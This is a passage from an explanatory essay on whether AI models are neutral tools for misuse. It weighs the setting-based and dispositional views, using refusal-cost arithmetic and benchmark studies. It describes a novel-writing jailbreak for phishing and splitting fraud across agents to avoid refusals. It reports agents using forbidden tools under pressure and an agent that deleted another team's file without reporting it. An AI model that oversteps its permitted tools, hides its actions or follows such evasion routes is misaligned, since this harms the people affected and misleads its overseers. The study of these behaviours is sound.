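The main meta-analysis, *Effects of Weapons on Aggressive Thoughts, Angry Feelings, Hostile Appraisals* (2018), combines 78 studies with 7,668 participants. On a simple average, weapons increased aggressive thoughts, hostile interpretations and aggression, but not anger. Some of these averages did not hold up after the researchers adjusted for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results. An outside researcher, Joseph Hilgard, also discovered that the first author, Arlin James Benjamin, had miscoded some variables. In Retraction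 Watch's *Prominent video game-violence researcher loses another paper to retraction* (2018), Benjamin says that after the correction weapons still appeared to affect thoughts and appraisals, but the team could no longer conclude that they affected aggressive behaviour. Pictures of weapons also turned out to have a larger average effect than real weapons, which he could not easily explain.

An older set of studies gives little reason for confidence that weapons make people behave more aggressively, and behaviour is what matters here. *The weapons priming effect pt 2* (2016), a blog post rechecking an earlier meta-analysis, puts the average effect of weapons on aggressive behaviour close to zero, at 0.05 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.32. The earlier team had argued that people restrain themselves when they know someone is judging them, and that the effect is about 0.3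 among less wary participants. They may be right, but it is easy to find an effect in a subgroup after the overall result has turned out to be close to zero.

Benjamin (2024), in *Postscript to the Preceding*, also acknowledges that nearly all the experiments on weapons and aggressive thoughts come from a small circle of researchers, himself included, who use very similar methods. He knows of only one outside replication that he trusts, by a master's student who, as far as he knows, never published it. Other psychologists remain convinced of the effect, and the book chapter *The Weapons Effect* still says that simply seeing a weapon can increase aggression.

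A field experiment offers stronger evidence that a weapon changes behaviour, but not stronger evidence of why. In *The “Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect”*, Ariel, Lawes and colleagues (2019) studied the City of London police as they began issuing Tasers to frontline officers. The researchers randomly assigned 400 shifts to include an officer with a Taser and compared them with 400 shifts without one. Officers carrying Tasers used force, which here includes handcuffing, 48% more often, and their unequipped colleagues on the same shifts used it 19% more often. Most of the extra force did not come from firing Tasers, which officers did only twice in the year, according to the University of Cambridge.

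Ariel's explanation is that suspects became more aggressive when they saw the Taser, and that officers responded in kind. He points out that complaints did not rise, and recommends hiding the weapon. The direct evidence for his explanation is thin. Suspects assaulted officers six times on Taser shifts and three times on the others, and if Tasers made no difference, nine assaults would still split at least that unevenly about half the time. Officers may also have been more willing to use hands-on force when they had a Taser to fall back on. That would fit Morrow's model, because the Taser makes a confrontation less risky for the officer even if nobody becomes more aggressive.

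### The evidence from household gas

Public health offers better evidence that changing an artefact changes the amount of harm. In 1958, England and Wales began making household gas, then a common means of suicide, non-toxic. Suicide is not misuse, and blame has no place in discussing it, but the case shows that removing a means of harm from people's homes can reduce harm even when their troubles remain.

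Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, report that between 1962–63 and 1970–71 the rate of suicide by gas in England and Wales fell from 10.4 to 1.75 per 100,000. The overall suicide rate fell by a third, from 24.15 to 16.15. It would not have fallen if everyone had switched to another method. Some people probably did switch, and one study in the review reports a 28% rise in suicides by other methods.

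In the Netherlands, suicides by gas almost disappeared between 1962 and 1973, yet the overall rate rose by 31%. Switching to other methods cannot explain all of that increase, because suicides by other methods rose by about two and a half times as much as suicides by gas fell. Gas had been involved in only about a fifth of Dutch suicides, compared with more than two-fifths in England and Wales, so removing it could reduce the total by less. Across 62 studies of restrictions on poisons in 26 countries, Lim and colleagues found no equivalent shift to other methods, and they attribute changes in the use of those methods to historical trends.

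These are comparisons over time, not experiments, and many other things changed over the eight years. Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, reviewed 20 systematic reviews of such measures and rated 12 critically low in quality, but still concluded that several kinds of restriction work. Making a common and lethal means less available can save lives even if nobody's distress has eased, partly because many attempts are impulsive. The change also preserved the legitimate uses of gas, since people could still heat their homes and cook with it.

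Small obstacles may have less effect on AI misuse. An organised fraudster has time to look for another tool, so a blocked request is only a minor setback. But someone who wants to humiliate an acquaintance on a bad evening is more like Iris, and a small obstacle could be enough to stop them.

### Blame and likelihood

Defenders of neutrality such as Pitt reply that machines don't make anyone do anything. The user chooses to commit the act and can't blame the machine. On this view, a restaurant owner who posts fake reviews because it has become easy is still to blame for giving in to the temptation.

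Miller replies that artefacts do make people do things. A wall around a luxury housing complex makes the neighbours walk around it, and an uncomfortable toilet seat at work gets employees back to their desks sooner. But nobody in these examples is tempted into wrongdoing, so they don't show that the restaurant owner has an excuse. It is better to concede that all 550 owners who post fakes with the model's help are to blame, even though 450 of them would not have posted any without it. Blame depends on what each owner knew and chose, while the figure of 450 comes from comparing how many owners post fakes with and without the model.

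Whether a tool affects how much harm occurs is separate from whether anyone is to blame. When England and Wales changed their gas supply, deaths fell, although nobody had been at fault. If someone writes a threat in pen but would otherwise have used pencil, the writer is wholly to blame and the pen made no difference.

Defenders of neutrality who want to punish misuse have a further reason to care about how risky or difficult an act is. Punishment deters people by making an act riskier, and the fear of getting caught is already part of what holds the restaurant owners back. When Musk warned that people who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences, he assumed that users respond to such risks. If they do, they will presumably also respond when a model saves them an evening's work.

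The critic is therefore right that people do more wrong when tools make it easier, and the neutralist is right that this does not excuse them. It remains open whether the toolmaker is also at fault. Illies and Meijers hold that designers have a "second-order responsibility" for how they change other people's options, and that this does not reduce the user's own responsibility. They add that the designer's responsibility need not be less than the user's, since Fagin, who trains Oliver Twist to pick pockets, is worse than his pupil.

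Morrow is more cautious about inventors, because he thinks the effects of their inventions are often impossible to foresee and that engineers would stop inventing if society punished them for every abuse. He thinks people can more often predict which of several designs for the same invention will do the least harm, given its users' actual preferences. He imagines a website about political candidates' records. If it takes time and expertise to understand, lobbyists will use it and most voters won't bother. An easier version with the same information would help the voters.

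## The view that risk lies in the setting, not in the model

To make only the harmful uses of a model harder, designers need to tell them from the harmless ones. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that designers often cannot do this from the request alone, because whether an output does harm depends on who uses it and for what. They therefore think that in most cases it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without specifying a setting.

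Narayanan and Kapoor think there is a limit to what common approaches to AI safety can achieve, because those approaches are based on the idea that safety is a property of the model. When they wrote, AI companies were investing in red teaming, in which testers attack a model before its release, and researchers were trying to make refusals harder to get round. Policymakers were trying to decide how much computation in training made a model dangerous, and had more or less settled on 10²⁶ operations.

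Like Howard, they compare models to computers, because nobody can build a computer that is useless for bad purposes. But they accept that AI adds to harm and that defending against it puts a heavy burden on everyone else, so they don't treat it as a neutral tool. Now that anyone can fake a realistic video, for instance, we all need new ways to judge what is authentic. They think developers, who profit from the good uses, morally ought to bear some of the burden of the bad ones, whereas comparing Grok to a pen implies that xAI has no such duty. In 2024, though, they saw no legal tool to make developers bear it.

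### The phishing email

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, breaks a phishing attack on employees of a large company into steps. The attacker's software scans social media, picks out employees who have posted personal details, and has a model write a message to each of them. It then uses the passwords that victims give away to get into their accounts.

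The message might mention a project the employee is working on and its approaching deadline, then ask her to open an attachment. Managers send emails like this every day. The harmful part is the attachment, or the web page behind a link, and the model never receives either. It receives a request for a persuasive email about a deadline. Only the attacker's code, which joins the steps together, contains the whole plan.

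The fraudster doesn't need a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something it would normally refuse, so the problem would remain even if developers made refusals impossible to bypass. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same is true of propaganda, since a model that refused to write anything false could still summarise true news stories for someone who then added misleading context. They cite research in which true but misleading posts contributed 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false ones.

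Some phishing emails are recognisable from their text alone. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the internet-security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026) reproduces a jailbreak in which the user pretends to be writing a novel. The character has to email a woman about exclusive Taylor Swift tickets and get her to reply with her credit card information. A model could reasonably treat the request for card information as a warning sign. But a more careful attacker would put that request on a web page linked from the email, so the argument from missing context applies best to attackers who know to keep such signs out of their prompts.

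### What a refusal rule costs

Suppose a model receives a million requests to write emails, and 100 come from fraudsters but read just like the rest (the numbers are invented). Any refusal rule will then block the same proportion of fraudulent and legitimate requests. Refusing 1% of requests stops one malicious email on average and blocks 9,999 legitimate ones, while refusing them all stops 100 and blocks 999,900.

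Whether that is worthwhile depends on three quantities. Let p be the share of requests that are malicious, H the harm prevented by refusing a malicious one, and C the cost of refusing a legitimate one. When the requests all read the same, refusing them does more good than harm only if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

Suppose a wrongful refusal wastes $1 of somebody's time and the average phishing email costs its victim $50 (most cost nothing). Refusing every request would then waste $999,900 of people's time to prevent $5,000 of fraud, or less, because fraudsters can write their own emails.

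The result changes if a filter can distinguish malicious requests from honest ones accurately enough. A filter that caught 90 of the 100 malicious requests and wrongly blocked 1% of honest users would save $4,500 but cost about $10,000. If it wrongly blocked only 0.1%, it would cost about $1,000 and be worth having. The argument therefore depends on malicious requests being hard to distinguish as well as rare.

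Narayanan and Kapoor originally gave sexual images made without the subject's consent as an exception to their rule. After a reader objected, they added a correction calling such images an excellent example of it. The model has no information about whether the person in the picture has consented, so it can refuse the abusive requests only by refusing all requests for intimate images. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that worthwhile, unlike refusing to write any emails, because the harm of wrongly refusing a request, relative to wrongly allowing one, is smaller for intimate images than for emails.

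The same calculation shows why. Suppose each abusive image does $1,000 of harm and a wrongful refusal again costs $1. The $1,000 figure is crude, because money is a poor measure of this kind of harm.

| One million requests for | Malicious requests | Harm prevented by refusing all | Cost of refusing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking emails | 100 | $5,000 | $999,900 |
| Sexual images of real people, if 10% have consented | 900,000 | $900 million | $100,000 |
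| Sexual images of real people, if 90% have consented | 100,000 | $100 million | $900,000 |

The model has no more information about consent than about the link in the email, but for the images, refusing every request is sensible even if most of the people shown have agreed. In practice a blanket rule has a bigger downside than the table suggests, because a model that can't reliably tell a real person from an invented one has to refuse some art and fiction too. Rescorla thinks that companies hosting image models can probably block most explicit pictures, because software can already detect nudity, but that there is no general way to check consent.

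Narayanan and Kapoor still make an exception for child sexual abuse material, which is wrong however it is used. For such requests p is 1, and no context could make them legitimate. In practice, developers still have to judge age, and Rescorla notes that it is hard to tell a person just under 18 from one just over.

Missing context therefore limits what defaults can do about phishing much more than what they can do about sexual images of real people.

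### Defences outside the model

If the model can't recognise a phishing email, later defences may still catch it. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on email scanners, lists of malicious web addresses, browser and operating-system protections, and staff training. These defences have improved over decades of attacks by humans. To stop bioweapons, they would screen orders for materials, because they think information is easy to find and the hard parts are obtaining the ingredients, growing the pathogen and spreading it.

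They also want companies that host models to monitor accounts. An analyst who sees hundreds of requests from one customer has much more information than a model answering one of them, and can sometimes work backwards from a real attack. The company does this monitoring outside the model, so the developer still has a role even if risk lies in the setting. In 2024 they acknowledged that developers published too little for anyone to know how well monitoring worked.

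Proponents of this view think red teaming should warn defenders about what attackers will soon be able to do, not try to establish whether anyone can misuse a model, since someone always can. They would put outsiders in charge of it because a company has a reason not to look. If it found that its model could automate hacking, it might have no way to prevent this, and would then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing such a model.

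*AI as Normal Technology* goes further than the 2024 essay in one respect, calling the weakness of trained refusals inherent and probably unfixable. But it grants that refusals can create friction for casual misusers. This concession is larger than it may seem because, in Morrow's model, these are the people a small extra obstacle is most likely to stop.

### Marginal risk

The setting also determines how much a model adds to a harm, because people may already have other ways to cause it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a six-step method for assessing this marginal risk. They designed it for models with public weights and tried it on two misuses.

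| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Digitally altered sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups make images of acquaintances and public figures |
| Assess the risk without open models | Attackers have long had automated tools for finding flaws | People used Photoshop and face-swapping software, and one Telegram bot produced over 100,000 images |
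| Assess existing defences | Organisations use several layers of security, search their own software and pay outsiders to report flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software is everywhere |
| Look for evidence of added risk | The team knew of no successful malicious use of open models | People had made vast numbers of images, with models tuned to depict particular people and little skill |
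| Ask how easily defences could adapt | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems | Many models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can contain them, though platforms can remove the specially tuned ones |
| State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better tools, and the balance with attackers doesn't shift dramatically | People will go on misusing models already released, even if later ones are safer |

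The team concluded that open models added little risk in the first case and considerable risk in the second. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete. Those six could still be right, but on their own they didn't show that open models had increased the risk to society.

This view is closer to the idea of a use tendency than its slogan suggests, because people who locate risk in the setting found that one class of models added much more to one harm than to another. The difference comes partly from the setting, such as the tools that hackers already had, and partly from what the models can do, since anyone can tune an open image model to produce a particular woman's likeness. But the method doesn't establish a use tendency by itself, because it doesn't compare the growth in harm with the growth in legitimate uses. Kapoor and colleagues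 acknowledge that it offers no way to weigh benefits against risks and can't cover risks nobody has thought of.

The choice of baseline matters too. If ten successive models each increase some harm by 10% over the one before, the harm becomes 2.6 times as common. Assessors who compare each new model only with the last one will see only a small increase each time, so they also need a fixed baseline.

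The finding about software flaws dates from February 2024 and rests on the assumption that the *offence–defence balance*, whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more, would not change dramatically. That assumption now looks doubtful, so the finding needs to be tested against later evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, write that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cybersecurity, and that AI agents may plausibly upset the balance. Rescorla thinks the situation already favours attackers. After a wave of critical flaws came to light in October 2026, Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his view that open models had not brought disaster, but said he was nervous about it.

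A shift in the offence–defence balance towards attackers would damage only part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they explain that their position on misuse rests on that balance and on society's ability to strengthen its defences. It doesn't depend on AI spreading slowly through the economy, since an attacker needn't wait for an organisation to adopt it. They also argue that restricting access to the best models helps for at most a few months, until open models catch up. If attackers gain the advantage, models will still lack context, but H will be larger, and a developer may then be justified in refusing requests that are almost always innocent.

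### Replies and revisions

The AI-law researcher Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. He thinks deciding which takes skill, and that blanket statements excluding either don't help. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor had already made exceptions and said only that the *primary* defences belong outside the model. By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, were recommending something O'Keefe could accept, a broad range of defences with model alignment as one part and society's resilience at the centre.

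O'Keefe's point matters most where one success would be catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be sure of not helping a bioterrorist. But a developer needn't aim for certainty. It could refuse a narrow range of questions about making pathogens more dangerous, even though nearly everyone who asks them is honest, because a single attack might kill thousands of people. Whether this is worth doing depends on how much the refusal would hinder a terrorist who can look elsewhere.

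Developers can also limit what a model can do. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, distinguish limits imposed through the training data, through changes to the model's weights or internal representations, and through guardrails on the finished system. An image model that never learned to depict naked bodies could not undress a stranger in a photo, however the user phrased the request, and that safety would be a property of the model. But the model also couldn't help a medical illustrator who needed such images, and if its weights were public, someone might train the ability back in.

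Rescorla doubts that guardrails, meaning trained refusals and filters, can stop sophisticated users at all. He considers them modestly effective on models that a company hosts. But a capable attacker can retrain an open model to stop refusing, with little loss of ability, or download a version that someone else has already altered. The attacker then has to supply the computing power and accept slightly worse results than the best models give. Rescorla's objection applies even when a user asks openly for something vile. Narayanan and Kapoor's requires that the user can hide the malice, but it would hold even if the model's refusals were unbreakable.

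Neither objection shows that refusals are useless against people who ask openly and wouldn't try hard to find another model. Rescorla himself expects that strict rules on mainstream platforms could significantly reduce the number of abusive sexual images. He also cites research suggesting that when Mr. Deepfakes, a site for such images, shut down, its users' activity moved elsewhere without falling overall. But people who sought out a specialised site were presumably more committed than people who come across an "edit" button under a photograph.

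### Agents that see the whole task

The phishing argument depends on the model getting only one small piece of the job. Many models now work as agents, which carry out a series of actions towards a goal. As Rescorla describes it, a program sends the model the user's instructions and a list of tools, such as a browser or an email account. The model selects a tool, the program runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the job is done. If a fraudster gives the whole phishing operation to one agent, the model's input includes the employees' profiles, the fake login page and the stolen passwords, which used to be only in the attacker's code.

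This can change the calculation a great deal. Among requests for an urgent email, 0.01% were malicious. Among complete jobs that collect passwords from a company's staff, perhaps half are, and the rest come from security firms testing a client's employees with permission. With the earlier costs of $50 for helping with a malicious request and $1 for refusing a legitimate one, refusing is worthwhile once about 2% of requests are malicious. Refusing a security test would cost far more than $1, but a successful phishing campaign would also cost far more than $50.

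In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to giving models more context. A model that knew a great deal about its users could judge their intentions better, but giving it that information would violate the security principle of least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the access it needs. It would also create new opportunities to steal personal data. These are good reasons not to let a model read someone's private messages before it writes an email for them. The objection is weaker when an agent already needs the incriminating information to do its job.

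A fraudster can still falsely claim that the client has authorised the test. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that context inferred from a request is easy to fabricate, and proposes checking users' institutional affiliation or identity instead. Such checks would let the honest tester through, but they add information from outside the model, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

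The fraudster can also divide the job among several agents so that none receives enough of it to recognise the fraud. An organised gang can easily write the code needed to join the pieces, perhaps with a model's help, since that code may look ordinary too. Someone with little skill is more likely to give one agent the whole job, so an agent's refusal has the best chance of stopping this kind of fraudster.

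## The view that trained models have dispositions of their own

Unlike a hammer, an AI agent can refuse to be used for harm, such as running a phishing campaign. Two models with the same abilities can get the same request from the same person, and one may carry it out while the other declines. On the dispositional view, this difference belongs to the models, since everything else is the same, and it can make misuse more or less common.

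Other artefacts also restrict access. A gun safe stays shut without the key, but it opens for a murderer who has one. A model's response depends on what the user asks for. The same model may write the invoice email and decline to undress the stranger, although both requests come through the same text box. Its developers could not have written a rule for every request. They trained it on examples, and that training also determined how it responds to requests nobody had anticipated.

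A disposition doesn't require a mind. Sugar in a packet is soluble because it would dissolve if put in water, and in the same sense a model can be disposed to refuse a request that nobody has made yet. Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, likewise defines a model's alignment by its behaviour, to avoid having to decide what it would mean for a model to have moral values.

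### Training for helpfulness alone

An early experiment at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows how much training can change a model's willingness to do harm. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) recruited people to talk to language models and choose between two replies at each turn. Some asked for help with ordinary tasks, such as editing a document, and picked the better reply. Others tried to get help with something harmful, such as planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply so that the researchers could train against it.

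The team used these choices to train preference models, which score replies as a human judge might, and then trained assistants by reinforcement learning to produce replies that scored well. Assistants trained only on the helpfulness choices were far easier to lead into harm than assistants trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness choices, which were still very helpful. This may be because the more harmful reply is often the more helpful one to the person asking, as a plan is to someone who wants to rob a bank. A preference model trained only to recognise helpfulness did much worse than chance at recognising harmlessness, so it must usually have given the more harmful reply the higher score.

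The helpful-only assistants' willingness to help with crime was an unintended by-product of training them to give people what they ask for. The other assistants' refusals didn't come from a general loss of ability, since the larger models did as well or better on most standard tests after this training. The experiment is dated, because today's models are far more capable. It also relied on people who were trying to elicit harmful help, so it doesn't show how often ordinary users would have wanted or obtained it.

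### Machines that choose

In his IEET commentary on Morrow's argument, Danaher suggests that the neutrality thesis has seemed so natural because, for most of history, there has been someone to praise or blame for technology's effects. Technology had those effects only because people invented and used it. He thinks the thesis might lose its appeal if technologies had preferences of their own and acted on them. When he wrote, he judged that we were "almost there, but not quite".

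An agent may be a problem for the thesis even if it has no preferences in any rich sense. If it takes hundreds of steps to finish a job and its user checks only the result, no person chose most of those steps.

Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, use Pitt's own account of values against him. Pitt thinks that values rank states of affairs and guide choices. A bridge makes no choices, but an AI agent that trades on a financial market does. It could trade honestly, or it could mislead other traders about demand by placing large orders and cancelling them before they go through. Swoboda and Lauwaert argue that choosing between options requires ranking them, and therefore requires values.

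They also think Pitt takes the idea of a value "in" an object too literally. On their reading, a technology carries a value if its design alone gives good reason to expect its effects to fit that value. Their evidence that AI can carry values comes from text-based games, in which an agent reads about its situation and decides what to do. They discuss building morality into such an agent through an "artificial conscience" or through "ethical prompting", which relies on the agent's instructions. Agents with these additions behaved more ethically than agents without them.

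Pitt could answer that ranking options is not the same as endorsing any of them, since a chess program ranks moves and presumably endorses none. That is a fair reply, but it defends only the claim that machines lack values of their own. It doesn't address the claim about expected effects, which matters more for misuse. If a change in design makes an agent behave better in the same game, the design has a tendency in the sense that Swoboda and Lauwaert need.

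The games test how an agent pursues a goal, which is only indirect evidence about misuse. An agent that avoids stealing on its way to a treasure might still help a user who asks for advice on theft. Anyone who controls the instructions can also delete the values written into them.

### Measuring a trait

Evaluators usually measure a propensity by giving a model a set of prompts and reporting how often it shows the behaviour. The resulting percentage depends heavily on which prompts are in the set. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues try to get round this by estimating the strength of the trait itself and using it to predict answers to new questions. In their full formula, the probability that a model answers a question well is

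P = σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ)) ÷ σ(a′r)²

As before, θ is the strength of the trait and σ is the S-shaped curve, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ). The band in which success is likely runs from l to u, and r is half its width. The steepness a′ equals a + e^(1/r) − 1, where a is the baseline steepness, so a narrower band gives a steeper curve. Dividing by σ(a′r)² makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band. The probability is roughly a half at l and u.

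One of their questions is about a researcher who can have $500 for certain, $400 for certain, or a 75.2% chance of $515. The $500 is best, because the gamble is worth only about $387 on average. On the scale for this trait, positive numbers mean caution and negative numbers mean a taste for risk, and the question's band runs from −1 to +3. That makes r equal to 2. If a is 1, a′ is about 1.65 and the formula gives these results:

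| Strength of the trait (θ) | Probability of choosing the $500 |
|---|---|
| −2.79 (strongly risk-seeking) | 5% |
| −1 (lower limit) | 54% |
| 0 (neutral) | 90% |
| +1 (middle of the band) | 100% |
| +3 (upper limit) | 54% |

The first row uses the trait strength the team measured for Meta's small model Llama 3.2 when it had no special instructions. The formula brings the curve down at +3 because the scale ends there, even when more caution would do no harm. This makes the last row look wrong, since an extremely cautious chooser would surely take a guaranteed $500.

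The team tested four traits: a preference for red over blue, caution about risk, introversion, and a habit of making confident claims about things one doesn't know. They prepared 1,412 multiple-choice questions, easy enough that a wrong answer would reveal bias rather than lack of skill. Another model, GPT-4.1, set the band for each question using a written scale. Twelve models answered the questions, both without special instructions and under seven instructions ranging from an extreme preference one way to an extreme preference the other. For each model and instruction, the team estimated θ as the value that made the pattern of right and wrong answers most probable.

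The models' defaults differed widely. On risk, they ranged from −2.79 for Llama 3.2 to 1.10 for a small model that DeepSeek had adapted from another Llama model. Adding traits to abilities improved predictions only slightly on tests the team had not written. On a measure where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, the gain was about 0.02 when the predictor had not been trained on any of the test's questions, and close to zero when it had been trained on some of the others.

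None of the four traits concerns misuse or resembles the more alarming propensities on the EU's list. A model's preference for red cars is not evidence of whether it will help a stalker. The method could in principle measure willingness to help with harmful requests, but every question needs a correct answer, because success means choosing that answer. Most people would agree that the correct response to a request to undress a stranger in a photograph is to refuse. But nobody could set a band for requests whose harm depends on the sender, such as the urgent email about an invoice, so a misuse scale built this way would leave them out.

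### Choosing a forbidden tool

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) deals with more dangerous behaviour. It tests what models would do if they had dangerous abilities, whether or not they have them yet. Each model gets a job and a set of simulated tools. One tool does the job safely, and another gets the same result by harmful means. The instructions forbid using the harmful tool and describe the damage it would cause. Since the forbidden tool takes no more skill than the safe one, a model that uses it shows a propensity rather than a capability.

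The 979 scenarios cover biosecurity, chemical security, cybersecurity and "self-proliferation", which includes a model copying itself or gathering resources without permission. In every scenario, the safe tool fails and returns an error message that attributes the failure to the underlying system. The model can try again, give up or use the forbidden tool. It then receives up to twelve messages, each more pressing than the last and from increasingly senior people. Each run applies one of six kinds of pressure: deadlines, financial losses, scarce resources, threats to the model's own operation, offers of more power, or signs that nobody is watching. Each scenario has six versions, which makes 5,874 tasks.

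The team also gave each forbidden tool two names, one of which sounded harmless. For example, one tool's name referred to forcing an escalation of privileges to reach some logs, while its harmless-sounding name referred to enabling direct access to them. The tool's function and the warning about it stayed the same. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each model used the forbidden tool at least once.

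| Model | No pressure, harmful name | Up to full pressure, harmful name | Up to full pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 40.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 47.1 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9 | 22.9 | 48.5 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 15.6 | 33.2 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 46.1 | 61.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9 | 55.4 | 61.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6 | 66.5 | 83.7 |
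| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5 | 68.0 | 74.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8 | 75.2 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 84.3 |

These results are good evidence for the dispositional view. Every model faced the same jobs, tools and messages, yet Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used the forbidden tool more than seven times as often as OpenAI's o3. People who think the risk comes from the setting can cite the same table, because pressure raised GPT-4o's score almost tenfold.

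The effect of the names is harder to excuse, because renaming the tools nearly quadrupled o4-mini's score even though the model was given the same warning. When the researchers asked whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tools, the models correctly answered "no" over 99% of the time. Sehwag and colleagues call this shallow alignment, meaning that the models respond to alarming words more than to consequences.

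The scores don't predict how often this happens in ordinary work. A run can last 156 turns, a single use of the forbidden tool counts as failure, and there is no other way to finish the job. If the model gives up, it is simply sent the next message. In a real office, the agent could usually ask somebody to fix the safe tool. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since released better ones.

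Models were more prone to some kinds of harm than others. When the forbidden tool had a harmful name and the models were under pressure, they used it in 34% of biosecurity scenarios on average, 44% in chemical security, 53% in self-proliferation and 56% in cybersecurity. The relative gap was much wider for o4-mini, at 4% in biosecurity and 31% in cybersecurity. The team suggests this may be because models have had a lot of training on code and perhaps little safety training about self-proliferation. But the scenarios differ between fields, so the rate in cybersecurity may be higher because the forbidden tools there looked more like ordinary office software.

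Sehwag and colleagues also compared safety with general ability, measured by ratings on the LMArena leaderboard, and found a correlation of only about 0.10. They conclude that more capable models aren't automatically safer. That is reasonable, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable and had the worst score under pressure. But with only twelve models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6, so the result doesn't establish that ability and safety are unrelated.

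In the *PropensityBench* scenarios, nobody asks the model to do harm. The researchers treat the agent itself as the threat, whereas misuse starts with a person who intends harm or is indifferent to it. The two could be connected, because an agent that gives in to an impatient manager might also give in to a fraudster who invents a deadline, but *PropensityBench* doesn't test this.

### Cheating and misuse

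Newer models also differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting what it had done.

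According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Rates also varied between models from the same company. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, about an eighth of the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

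Britain's AI Security Institute found a narrower range of cheating rates in its own cybersecurity tests, where models search for a hidden piece of text within set limits. It counts any forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 11.4% to 14.1% for three OpenAI models and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus, over 475 runs each. CyberScoop reports that the institute found no link between cheating and capability, and that its researchers suspect the cause lies in how developers train and align the models, which would make cheating a propensity in the strict sense.

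Cheating can also distort measurements of capability. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* points out that a model may seem able to do a difficult task when it has only exploited a flaw in the test. An evaluator who missed this could overestimate how much the model would help an attacker.

It is less clear whether a model's cheating is evidence of how it would respond to misuse. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that cheating when little is at stake is a bad sign for higher-stakes cases. InternetUA's report mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 that gives this view some support. In that study, models that learned to cheat during training went on to behave badly in more serious ways. If learning to cheat makes a model generally disregard rules and other people, it could also make the model more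 likely to help someone break rules.

But a model that rarely cheats may still help with misuse. A perfectly obedient model would never cheat the person who gave it a job, but it would help every fraudster who asked, as Anthropic's helpful-only assistants tended to do. A low rate of cheating could therefore come from obedience, which does nothing to prevent misuse, or from something more like regard for other people, which would. The test results can't show which, because in the test's scenarios the cheating goes against what the user wants. If the user asked for the cheating, an obedient model would presumably do it.

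Gray Swan measures misuse separately, by attacking models with prompts that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. Single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. Astra did better than Neon on both cheating and misuse, but two models are too few to show that results on one predict results on the other. The attack results are more useful than the cheating results for assessing misuse.

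### Whether the tendencies last

A use tendency has to be a lasting feature of the model, but a few lines of instruction can change some of these traits. For each model and trait, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues calculated the correlation between the level they told the model to adopt and the level they then measured. The correlation was 0.9 or higher in 37 of 48 cases. A trait that anyone can raise or lower this way seems to belong to the model and its instructions together.

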